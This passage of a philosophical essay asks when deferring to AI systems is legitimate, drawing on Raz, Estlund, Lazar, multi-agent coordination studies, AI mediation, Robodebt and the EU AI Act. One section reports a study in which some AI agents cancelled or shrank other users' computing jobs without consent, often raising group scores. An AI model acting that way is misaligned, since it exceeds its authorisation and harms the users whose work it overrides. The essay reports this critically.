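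Raz could answer that they don't base their orders on George's reasons, but that answer works only if the dependence thesis is a condition of legitimacy, as Kirby thinks. The encyclopedia suggests that authority needs a minimally just system around it, so a regime like this could have at most "some pockets of authority", such as traffic regulation. Adams would require an authority to be trustworthy and to accept responsibility for changing what people ought to do. Trustworthiness seems a sensible requirement for a routing company, because drivers can't easily tell whether it sends them to the ring road to ease traffic or because a petrol station there pays it to.

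The company might not even need to give directives. If its app showed Anna only the ring road, she would take it without realising she had a choice. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, calls this pre-emptive governance, which controls people by shaping what they can do. The term is unrelated to Raz's pre-emption thesis. Lazar imagines a virtual city whose designers have made it impossible to break the rules. Nobody there has to obey anything, but one can still ask what gives the designers the right to choose the rules.

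Raz's test is awkward to apply to such a city, because it compares trying to follow a directive with not trying to. Lazar separates what power is used for, how it is used and who has the right to use it. Facebook's Oversight Board, for instance, may often reach reasonable decisions by careful procedures, but he thinks it lacks authority because the company created it unilaterally. On his view, the right to govern has to come from the people governed, through democratic procedures, so he demands equality as well as good results.

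### One agent for everyone or one each

A new version of the routing problem arises when people send AI agents to act for them. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had an agent of their own. They tested five leading models in 77 scenarios where people had to share something:

- a computing budget for researchers' overnight jobs
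- a queue of software changes waiting for approval before a deadline
- a clinic's full calendar
- a group order or booking

When the team's agents could message each other, the shared agent produced better results for the group in every setting. The table gives the figures for two Claude models. The budget and queue figures are percentages of the best possible total value. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also finding a new slot for the displaced patient.

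| | Opus 5, shared agent | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| **Software queue** | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| **Clinic** | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

With the computing budget, the teams behaved like the strangers at the accident before anyone took charge. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead did better at every size, even when the lead could only advise. When they also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the shared agent.

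Elsewhere a leader mattered less. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they all knew the release manager's order of priorities. Clinic teams overtook the shared agent when each agent had clearer instructions, chiefly to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments. For group orders, letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference, but stopping agents from ordering before they had read their messages helped much more. These results support the critics who say that coordination often needs better information or rules rather than somebody to obey.

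Besides being in charge, the shared agent had the advantage of receiving every user's request directly, while each agent in a team started with only its own user's. And the scores measure how well the group did, not whether each user did better. If the shared agent drops one programmer's change so that three others can go through, that programmer is in the same position as Anna when she always takes the ring road.

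GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Another AI model judged whether there was consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. But a user whose job was cancelled would be unlikely to accept the higher total score as proof that the agent had the right to cancel it.

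### Helping a group agree

An AI system could instead help people choose a plan themselves. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People write down their opinions on a question, one language model drafts statements for the whole group, and a second predicts how strongly each person will endorse each draft. The participants criticise the result, and the system revises it. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that in a large UK study, people rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a little over 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements, which took dissenting views into account and didn't simply side with the majority.

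A statement like this can make one plan salient without giving the system any right to rule. The drivers might all endorse alternating once they saw it written down. But the system looks for what people will endorse, which isn't always what they have reason to do. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system doesn't inform participants, so it could lead them to agree on a bad plan if none of them knew how the bridge slows down. The philosopher Volpe objects that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim for consensus.

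Later work has partly answered that objection. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that a system could also report what a group agrees on and where it still disagrees, leaving the disagreement for a vote or negotiation. The drivers, for example, might agree to split the traffic evenly and then vote on whether nurses should get extra days on the bridge.

*Habermolt* addresses a different limit, which is that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would let far more people take part, but it would also give each person their own agent again. In the group orders that Paliskara and colleagues studied, another agent had nearly always sent the user's special request to the agent placing the order. But when that agent placed the order, it had the request in its context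 only about half to two-thirds of the time.

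## Why better outcomes may not justify handing over public decisions

AI representatives could deliberate for people who don't have time to. A government could also skip the deliberation and let an AI system decide. If the system decided better than elected politicians, Raz's account would seem to support letting it decide.

Suppose a region has to close four of its twelve small hospitals and improve the rest. The elected council has a plan that would prevent 200 deaths a year, while an AI system has one that would prevent 240. The region could take hospitals away from the council and give them to a permanent board that carries out whatever the system recommends. The board's supporters could argue as follows:

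1. Residents already have reasons to want hospitals that save lives, including the lives of people they will never meet.
2. They would act on those reasons better by following the board than by following the council.
3. Independent researchers have compared the system's earlier plans with those of councils elsewhere, so residents can know this.
4. Residents lose little by not deciding for themselves, since one vote hardly ever changes a council's plans.
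5. The board can get hospitals and staff to comply.

If all this is true, the board seems to meet Raz's conditions and the council doesn't.

Raz's defence of democracy makes it hard for him to avoid the conclusion that better outcomes justify handing over public decisions. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) quotes him as saying that democracy "relies, for its legitimacy, on its ability to deliver sound decisions". Rondel compares this with Plato's argument that experts should rule because they know best. Raz, unlike Plato, is a democrat, but both justify political power by its results.

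A democrat could answer that voters are good judges when there are enough of them, as Aristotle thought. If 1,001 voters each have a 51 per cent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 74 per cent of the time. With 10,001 voters, that rises to about 98 per cent. But if each voter has only a 49 per cent chance, the figures fall to 26 and 2 per cent. Rondel quotes the American philosopher David Estlund's warning that people can easily be right less often than a coin flip, for example when they share a prejudice. If all the voters follow the same chatbot's advice, the majority is only as reliable as the chatbot.

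The board might also be fairer. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher discusses Tal Zarsky's argument that automated systems can protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, because programmers can build the same biases into the software, but he thinks careful programmers might be able to filter some of them out.

### How a government reaches its decisions

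Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, objects that the normal justification thesis judges directives without asking how anyone arrived at them. This is fine for a guitar teacher. If her exercises work, her pupil needn't care whether she found them in a book or by experience. Governments are different:

1. People think a government less legitimate if it shuts some citizens out of politics or lets donors buy influence.
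2. They think so even when its decisions are good.
3. The normal justification thesis takes no account of such faults unless they make the directives worse to follow.
4. So a government can pass the thesis without being legitimate.

Hershovitz thinks people have reason to care about taking part in public decisions because it gives them some control over the conditions they live in, shows them respect as equals and distributes power more fairly. He adds that citizens in a good democracy bind themselves, as a couple does when deciding together where to live. He admits that this is harder to say of citizens who are outvoted.

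The move from the second step to the fourth is the doubtful part. Someone may resent a government for making decisions in secret and still think she ought to obey its drug-safety laws. Hershovitz claims only to have made it plausible that procedure matters to legitimacy.

He also accepts that democracy can sometimes perform too badly to be justified. Raz agrees that participation is valuable enough to justify "some shortfall" in performance, so they differ mainly over how large a shortfall is acceptable. This becomes a problem for both of them as AI systems improve. It may be tolerable for a council to prevent 40 fewer deaths a year than the board, but a gap of 400 would be much harder to defend.

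### Being right without being in charge

Estlund's objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008) doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Danaher sets out the argument Estlund wants to resist: some public decisions are better than others, some people are better at recognising the better ones, and so decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people have the power. Estlund is willing to grant the first two claims, but he calls the inference to the third the expert/boss fallacy, because someone can be right about what others should do without being their boss. Darwall and Himma said much the same about advisers.

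Estlund adds the requirement that any authority over other people have a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view, where "qualified" means roughly "reasonable". Reasonable people can doubt any particular group's claim to know best, since its members may share biases that nobody has noticed. So experts could know best and still have no right to rule.

Danaher points out that the better judge needn't be a fixed class of people, and the same argument can be made for algorithms. Suppose all four hospitals that the AI system would close are in remote valleys. Residents could accept its forecast of deaths and still deny that saving 40 lives across the region justifies making every woman in the valleys travel two hours to give birth. Their disagreement would be about what matters, and the system's record of accurate forecasts wouldn't show that they were wrong. Estlund's requirement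 is therefore a much stronger objection to letting the system choose the region's priorities than to letting it make the forecasts.

Estlund's argument depends heavily on who counts as qualified. If people who think voting is worthless are qualified, democracy fails the requirement too. If they aren't, he has to explain why without assuming that democracy is justified. He also thinks a democratic procedure should at least produce better results than choosing at random.

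### Equality among citizens

Thomas Christiano, who devised the case of George and the chemical weapons factory, bases democratic authority on equality. His argument is roughly this:

1. Everyone's interests matter equally, and people should be able to see that their society treats them as equals.
2. People disagree about what equal treatment requires, and everyone's view is skewed towards the life they know.
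3. If one person imposes her view, the others can't see that she is treating them as equals, even if she is.
4. People can see that they are equals if they all have an equal say.
5. Someone who ignores the result puts her own judgement above her fellow citizens' and treats them as inferiors.

The fourth step is the easiest to question. A lottery would also give everyone an equal chance, and people in the valleys who lose every vote may not feel much like equals. Christiano allows for some of this by denying that a majority has authority to take away people's basic rights.

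Daniel Viehoff reaches a similar conclusion in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014) by asking how equals should deal with one another. If two friends share a flat and one always sets the temperature because her name is on the lease, they aren't living together as equals, even if she chooses sensibly. Viehoff argues that equals shouldn't let one side's greater power settle what they do. When they need a common rule, they can avoid this by using a procedure that gives them equal power. Each then has a duty to accept the result, even if they think it mistaken.

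This is convincing for friends, but it is less clear that millions of strangers have to treat each other the same way, or that elections give them equal power when some can afford to fund campaigns.

Both arguments are about one citizen standing above another, and an AI system isn't a citizen. If nobody could influence the system, the surgeon and the hospital cleaner would be equally powerless, and neither would have to accept the other's judgement as superior. An egalitarian might even prefer this arrangement to an election that the surgeon's friends had used their money to sway.

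In practice, somebody would choose the system's objective and install its updates, and would then have far more power than anyone else. But suppose nobody did. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, suggests that a system very likely has power over people itself if it can affect them substantially, could do otherwise, and isn't under anyone's effective control. The residents would then be equal in the way a king's subjects are. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, lists a separate value from equality, collective self-determination, which means that people together have real power over the terms on which they live. A system that nobody controls might leave the residents equal to each other, but it would take that power away from them.

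### Counting the duty to obey

Raz has a reply that would cover all these arguments. If citizens have a duty to obey elected bodies, that duty is one of the reasons that apply to them. Residents conform to it by following the council but not by following the board instead. The normal justification thesis can therefore favour the council, even though its plan saves fewer lives.

Raz doesn't count directives themselves among the reasons, but the reply isn't circular, because a duty to obey elected bodies would exist before the council issued any particular directive. In Enoch's terms, the directive triggers a standing duty.

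Hershovitz argues that this move leaves the thesis without content of its own. If kings ruled by divine right, their subjects would conform better to their reasons by obeying the king. The thesis would fit whichever theory of legitimacy turned out to be true, so it could no longer be a rival to any of them. Hershovitz also thinks the move misreads Raz, whose test for a directive about medicines is whether it helps people make better decisions about medicines, which is a separate question from how people ought to make those decisions.

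He seems right about a duty to obey. Showing that residents have this duty already explains the council's authority, and adding that they conform to the duty by obeying explains nothing more.

But Raz could count weaker reasons, such as the value of having a say or the unfairness of being shut out. These favor the council but don't settle whom to obey, because residents still have to weigh them against 40 deaths a year. The thesis would then help settle that question, but the council could lose its authority whenever a good enough AI system came along, which is a drawback for democrats. Raz can make democratic authority secure by counting the duty, or keep his thesis informative by counting only the weaker reasons, but it is hard to see how he could do both.

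### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher's own objection to what he calls algocracy, or government organised around algorithms, is that people can't follow it:

1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. The more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of its decisions.

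Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that the aim is to save space, but they can't find anything without the software. He thinks it wouldn't be enough for citizens to know only the aim of a tax system. They should also be able to examine and criticise the factors that lead it to investigate someone. He gives three reasons this is difficult: companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and new software runs on top of layers of older software.

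His first premise may be too demanding. Few residents understand how the council's own statisticians forecast deaths, and this alone doesn't seem to make the council's plans illegitimate. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. For example, someone who can't find out why she lost her benefits can't appeal properly. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so critics of algocracy need a different argument.

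The first part of this argument is persuasive. The second part would matter if software governed on its own. But the hospital board's members have obligations to residents, and they still have those obligations when they use software they can't explain.

Lazar's publicity requirement is easier to meet than Danaher's premise. It requires that a reasonably competent citizen be able to find out whether those who govern her have the right to do so and are keeping to the rules. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day, one of them tells a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. He was chosen but can't prove it, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him authority.

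This resembles Raz's knowability condition, but Lazar wants people to be able to know who authorised an authority and what limits it must respect. He thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, and that they can often explain the system rather than each decision. The board could therefore keep millions of calculations private, as long as it published the system's aim, who had approved that aim and how anyone could challenge the results.

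Supporters of the board could accept all this and still say that its competence gives it the right to govern. Lazar rejects that view, but here he mostly assumes that the right must come from democratic authorisation.

### Mistaking accuracy for legitimacy

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, find that writers on automated decisions often treat accuracy, fairness, efficiency or expertise as if they made a decision-maker legitimate. They point out, as Darwall does with his financial expert, that being better at managing a friend's money doesn't entitle anyone to manage it. They class Raz among the theorists who base legitimacy on results, and they think such theories have no answer for someone who accepts that the decisions are good but asks why these people are making them.

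Accuracy can also hide choices that somebody has to make. Suppose 200 of a benefits office's 10,000 claimants are committing fraud. The office's system gives each claimant a score, and the office accuses everyone who scores above a threshold.

| | Fraudulent claimants accused | Honest claimants accused | Claimants judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low threshold** | 180 | 490 | 94.9% |
| **High threshold** | 120 | 98 | 98.2% |
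| **Accuse nobody** | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |

The office would be more accurate if it accused nobody than if it used the low threshold, but it would catch no fraud. To choose between the two thresholds, someone has to decide whether catching another 60 fraudulent claimants is worth accusing another 392 honest ones. Reasonable people will disagree about this, and a programmer has no special right to settle it.

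Stone and Mittelstadt are most concerned about power that automation creates or transfers. When a government buys a system, its developer may gain influence over public decisions without authorisation from voters. They mention a trial chatbot on UK government websites. It ran on ChatGPT, so OpenAI gained some control over how people deal with their government. Individual consent can rarely justify such power, because people who need a public service usually can't get it elsewhere. Stone and Mittelstadt prefer democratic authorisation, in which everyone has equal influence over who gets the power and within what limits.

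They don't think voters or politicians need to make the technical decisions. Parliaments let insurance companies set premiums within the law without approving each one, and could treat AI systems similarly. This is sensible, but the fraud threshold looks like a technical setting too. A parliament that left all technical settings to experts would also be leaving them some of the most important political choices.

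Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" differently, to mean that the people under a power believe it is rightful. Social media companies gave people far more ways to speak and organise, but many users still asked why a few firms should make the rules. Abiri proposes that recognised public institutions set the rules for AI systems, explain them in forms people are used to, and give everyone a real chance to have a decision reviewed. These measures would help a legitimate hospital board win acceptance, but they could also help an illegitimate one. Stone and Mittelstadt warn that the public can be badly wrong about institutions, as it was about Volkswagen and Enron before their scandals.

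### Decisions that express who people are

In *Functional and Existential Authorities*, Cyr (2015) argues that Raz describes only one kind of authority. A functional authority earns obedience by the service it provides. An existential authority speaks for a community that its members regard as part of who they are. Cyr's example is a soldier whose officer orders her to attack a position as a diversion. She may well die, and Cyr thinks she has a reason to charge at strangers only as a member of her community, not as an individual. Raz could answer that she has a moral reason to protect other people, but this doesn't obviously explain why she should fight for her own country rather than a more deserving one.

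On this view, whether a public decision should be handed over depends on what it is about. Hardly anyone would mind if an AI system worked out the ambulance rota. But if a country let one decide which language its schools should teach in, or which of its dead to commemorate, it might get a wise answer that its citizens couldn't regard as their own.

Many decisions are of both kinds. Planners may see a valley hospital as 30 beds, while people in the valley see the place where they and their parents were born. Someone has to decide how much weight that attachment deserves, and if the AI system decides, it settles part of what the planners and residents disagree about. Cyr is also mainly describing how people think about authority, and a community may see a ruler as the embodiment of its identity even if he has no right to rule it.

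### Whether voters could authorise an AI system

If the right to govern comes from voters, perhaps they could give it to the board in a referendum. Lazar compares authorisation to consent. It has to be informed and public, and people must be able to withdraw it. So a vote for "better hospitals" wouldn't be enough, because the residents would need to know at least what the system aims at and roughly how it treats the valleys.

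The voters would also have to vote again if the power changed. Stone and Mittelstadt think a new relationship of power needs its own justification, whether the people who hold the power have changed or the power itself has. Voters needn't approve an update that makes the same calculations faster, but they should vote on one that gives less weight to travelling time, even if the developer calls it an improvement.

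The board's power should probably expire every few years unless voters renew it. If voters had to campaign to end it, it could last for decades because nobody organized a campaign, and people who were children when the referendum was held would never have had a say. The region would also need to keep some planners who could do the job without the system.

People who authorise an AI system to make public decisions can later withdraw that authority, but they can't always undo what the system did with it. A region can change a bad ambulance rota the following week, but if the system closes a maternity ward, the midwives will have moved away by the next vote. A general authorisation may therefore be enough for ambulance rotas, but elected politicians should approve each ward closure.

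### Advising officials and replacing them

The region could get most of the benefit without a board if the council kept its power and asked the system for a plan. If the council adopted the parts that account for nine-tenths of the system's advantage, it would prevent 236 deaths a year, compared with 240 under the board. Keeping the council would then mean four additional deaths a year instead of 40, and some of those four might occur because the region kept a ward open for good reason. This also weakens the argument from a growing gap, since a council with a better adviser can make better plans too.

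A council that approves every plan unread has power in appearance only. But councillors should nearly always agree with a good system, so their agreement is little evidence of whether they still hold power. The test, as with the graduate's choice of career, is whether different priorities would have led to a different plan. Voters are still in charge if, for example, a party wins by promising to protect the valley hospitals and the council then tells the system to give more weight to travelling time.

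The Court of Justice of the European Union made a similar distinction in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. So a company can't always avoid the rules on automated decisions by calling its system an adviser.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement and promised that it would make government contracts free of corruption. This seemed to give the AI more than an advisory role, but the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The post therefore legally gave Rama more power and the software none, so Albanians should hold him to account if Diella awards a contract unfairly.

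### A failed system and the law on oversight

Even simple software can do harm in a government's name. Under the Robodebt scheme, which Australia ended in 2020, the government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's income for the year and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits for the other half. The calculation would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so she would appear to owe money. People in her position had to prove that they didn't, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

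In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. It later agreed to refund or cancel more than A$1.7 billion of debts, and in 2023 a royal commission condemned Robodebt as neither fair nor legal. An elected government had introduced the scheme, so democratic authorisation is not enough. Robodebt failed Raz's test as well as Lazar's, since people who complied paid money they had no reason to pay.

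The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. The people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do
- watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system

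The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were set to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

The Act might not have covered Robodebt, because it isn't meant for software that only follows rules written by people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation would have been more useful, because it restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing, however simple the software. Where it allows such decisions, it generally requires safeguards, such as a chance to have a person review the case.

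Neither law ensures that the person will notice a mistake, and many of the trained doctors in Pakistan didn't. The oversight rules also mostly cover how officials use a system. An official could check every score from a fraud system without asking who chose the threshold or whether those people were elected.

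## Which decisions pass the test

Someone who wonders whether to let an AI system settle a decision can ask five questions, in this order:

1. Would she do better by her own reasons if she followed the system than if she didn't?
2. Could she know this, after an inquiry that suits the stakes?
3. Is it more important that she decides for herself?
4. If she defers, will somebody still be able to tell when the system goes wrong?
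5. Do other people have a claim to take part in the decision?

The first three are Raz's conditions. The fourth comes from what deference can do to people's skills, and the fifth from the objections to judging governments only by their results. The answers can't give the system a right to be obeyed, but they can show whether she may let its answer settle the matter. In the table, "deference justified" means that she may. "Advice only" means that she should consult the system but weigh its answer with everything else she knows. "Not justified" means that the system may supply facts, but its overall answer deserves no special weight. "Undetermined" means that the conditions don't yield a verdict.

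The verdicts apply to AI systems as of the end of 2026. Bail has three rows because the verdict depends on whose reasons count.

| Decision | Better by the person's reasons? | Knowable? | Deciding for oneself matters more? | Ability to check survives? | Others owed a say? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driving a car** | Yes | Yes, if the company publishes its mileage | Rarely | Yes, with better crash data | Yes, through licensing | Deference justified |
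| **Checking prescriptions for interactions** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Deference justified |
| **Diagnosing an illness** | On written cases | Not yet in clinics | No | At risk | No | Advice only |
| **Choosing a treatment** | Only on the odds | Only on the odds | Often | At risk | Rarely | Advice only |
| **Forecasting the next few months** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Deference justified |
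| **Forecasting what a plan would do** | Unclear | Rarely | No | In part | No | Advice only |
| **Bail, for the judge** | Not with present tools | In part | No | Yes | Yes | Advice only |
| **Bail, for the defendant** | Not if it jails him needlessly | No | He doesn't decide | Only if he can appeal | Yes, he should be heard | Not justified |
| **Bail, for the public** | Depends on the trade-off | In part | Yes, on the trade-off | With independent audits | Yes | Undetermined |
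| **Setting a national budget** | Only on the forecasts | Only on the forecasts | Yes | Hard to tell | Yes, everyone | Not justified |

### Driving a car

The evidence is strongest for driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 82 per cent fewer. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95 per cent rarer. These figures include every such crash the cars were in, whoever caused it.

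The company has an interest in these numbers, but outsiders have found something similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, selected from companies' 2021 to 2024 crash reports the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, while human drivers would have had around 200 over the same distance. Waymo's cars also had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

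Insurance claims show the same pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars led to 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Against people driving newer cars with modern safety technology, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, so the advantage has lasted as the service has grown.

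A driver would need less than a fifth of the average human rate of injury crashes to beat Waymo's cars. A careful driver could object to being compared with the average, which includes people who drive drunk or half asleep. But she could hardly find out whether her own rate is low enough, since even an average driver who covers 10,000 miles a year on these roads has an injury crash only about once in 27 years.

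Under the smallest-class rule, she should also look for places where the cars do worse. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than human drivers', but the service had only just started there and the sample was small. Waymo's later figures, from 21 million miles in the city, show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes, so the early result was a poor reason for people in Austin to keep driving themselves.

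The verdict doesn't cover every car that can steer itself. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can work out how often their cars crash per mile. A passenger in one of those cars may be just as safe, but she can't know it. The verdict also doesn't cover cars that need a driver to watch the road, because people get bored and stop watching.

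Raz's independence condition leaves room for people who love driving to keep doing it. For an average driver who covers 10,000 miles a year, driving herself instead of using a driverless car means roughly one more injury crash every 32 years. She might accept that risk for herself, but the injured person may be a cyclist who gets nothing from her enjoyment. Cyclists haven't agreed to share the road with driverless cars either, so public bodies should decide where the cars may go. Those bodies will need better data, because companies have to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS doesn't think this is enough to monitor a large expansion. If a software update made the cars less safe, regulators might be slow to notice.

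### Checking prescriptions

When a doctor adds an eleventh medicine to a patient's ten, the number of pairs that might interact rises from 45 to 55. A program can check all of them against published lists of dangerous combinations in a moment. The doctor or a pharmacist can look up any pair it flags, so nobody has to take the warning on trust. Hardly anyone has a reason to want to spot the interaction personally, apart from students who need the practice.

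Doctors override most of the alerts from their prescribing software, largely because so many are trivial. A program whose warnings are complete and accurate could therefore still fail the normal justification thesis for a doctor who has learned to dismiss them all. A better program would show her only the warnings that matter for each patient.

The program can also check only the medicines on the record. It can't warn a woman that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, may stop her contraceptive pill from working if she has never told anyone that she takes it.

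People are justified in deferring to an AI about whether a drug combination is dangerous, but not automatically about how to treat the patient. Someone with a serious infection may need the antibiotic despite the danger, with extra blood tests.

### Why diagnosis and treatment come apart

AI systems now do better than many doctors at diagnosing written cases. A 2026 study in *Science*, described by the medical reference service epocrates, tested OpenAI's o1 model on 143 difficult published cases. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3 per cent of cases and put it first in 52 per cent.

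The researchers also used records from real emergency patients (76, according to M3 Global Research). EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports that the model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in up to 81.6 per cent of cases, and that its lead over the doctors was largest at triage, when they knew least about the patient.

*Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The system also chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026). Both results came from a simulation. When Microsoft first published the work in 2025, it noted that the doctors had worked without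 colleagues or textbooks. A patient would otherwise see a doctor who has both, so the comparison overstates the system's advantage.

Results from clinics are much less impressive. A randomised trial in Kenya covered nearly 10,000 patient visits at 16 clinics, where software called AI Consult checked the work of clinical officers. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The software flagged his fast heart rate and prompted the officer to check his heart, where she heard what turned out to be a defect. Yet EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026) reports that, across the trial, the software made no significant difference to how often treatment failed within 14 days. An earlier study at the same group of clinics had found fewer documented errors.

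Most people who visit a clinic with a cold recover whatever anyone does, so the trial could have missed a benefit to a few patients like the boy. But other trials have also found that giving doctors a good system doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement among doctors who could use a language model. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a trial in which doctors worked faster, but no more accurately, with a system that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis.

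Doctors may have ignored good advice, which would be a reason to defer more. But somebody has to examine the patient and decide what to write down, and the AI Consult software couldn't hear the boy's heart. For now, a diagnosis from an AI system should usually count as advice. A clinic that has tested a system on its own patients, as with the moles, can defer to it on that task. So can someone with no doctor to ask, if she can describe her symptoms well enough.

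A correct diagnosis still leaves open what to do about it. Suppose a teacher has throat cancer. After surgery, 90 of every 100 patients like her are alive five years later, but they lose their natural voice. After radiotherapy, 80 are alive and keep it. If a life with her voice is worth 1 to her and a life without it is worth *v*, surgery is the better choice only when

0.9*v* > 0.8

which means that *v* must be above about 0.89. A colleague with the same tumour, who would hardly miss singing or lecturing, might put *v* at 0.95 and choose surgery. The teacher might put it at 0.7 and choose radiotherapy. They agree on every medical fact, and neither has made a mistake.

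A better AI system could discover that radiotherapy really saves 84 in 100, which would raise the threshold to about 0.93. But it couldn't learn *v* from medical records. It would have to ask her, perhaps after introducing her to people who have lived with each result, and so would be relying on her judgement about what matters.

This limits what trials of treatment advice can show. In one such trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, researchers gave 92 practising doctors five written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Doctors can score well on such cases by choosing what experts consider sensible, which for the teacher might be surgery.

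Not every treatment involves a choice like hers. If three antibiotics would all cure an infection with similar side effects, the patient's values give no reason to prefer one, and choosing between them is much like diagnosis. Treatment is marked "advice only" because of the cases where people must give up one thing they care about to get another.

### Forecasting for planners

A port manager who needs to know how many ships will arrive next quarter can now get a forecast from AI bots that is about as good as a professional forecaster's. In the summer of 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by about 20 points.

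This doesn't prove that the two sides are equally good, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But without the bots, the manager would probably rely on her own guess, not on ten professionals. She needs to choose her bots carefully, because a team of all 274 bots did 12 points per question worse than the professionals.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using different questions. *Not So Fast*, by the company Good Judgment, disagrees. It argues that forecasts from systems that rely on market prices move whenever the market does, while the company's own forecasters can resist overreacting to news. Good Judgment sells its forecasters' predictions and admits that its experience with AI covers only a small sample.

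Planners more often want to know what will happen *if* they do something. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are hard to score because a town either builds a flood wall or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose towns mostly build flood walls when their engineers expect a flood. A system might correctly forecast a 30 per cent chance of flood damage in towns that build a wall this year and 10 per cent in towns that don't. A planner who concluded that walls increase the risk of damage would leave her town unprotected. She should ask the system for its reasons and treat its forecast as advice.

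### Bail for the judge, the defendant and the public

A judge who sets bail decides whether an arrested person awaiting trial goes free, has to pay first or stays in jail. Her reasons come largely from the law. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) discusses New York cases in which she could consider only the risk that he would flee or be rearrested. An accurate prediction would therefore cover nearly everything she was supposed to weigh. Sentencing is different because a judge also has to consider what punishment someone deserves.

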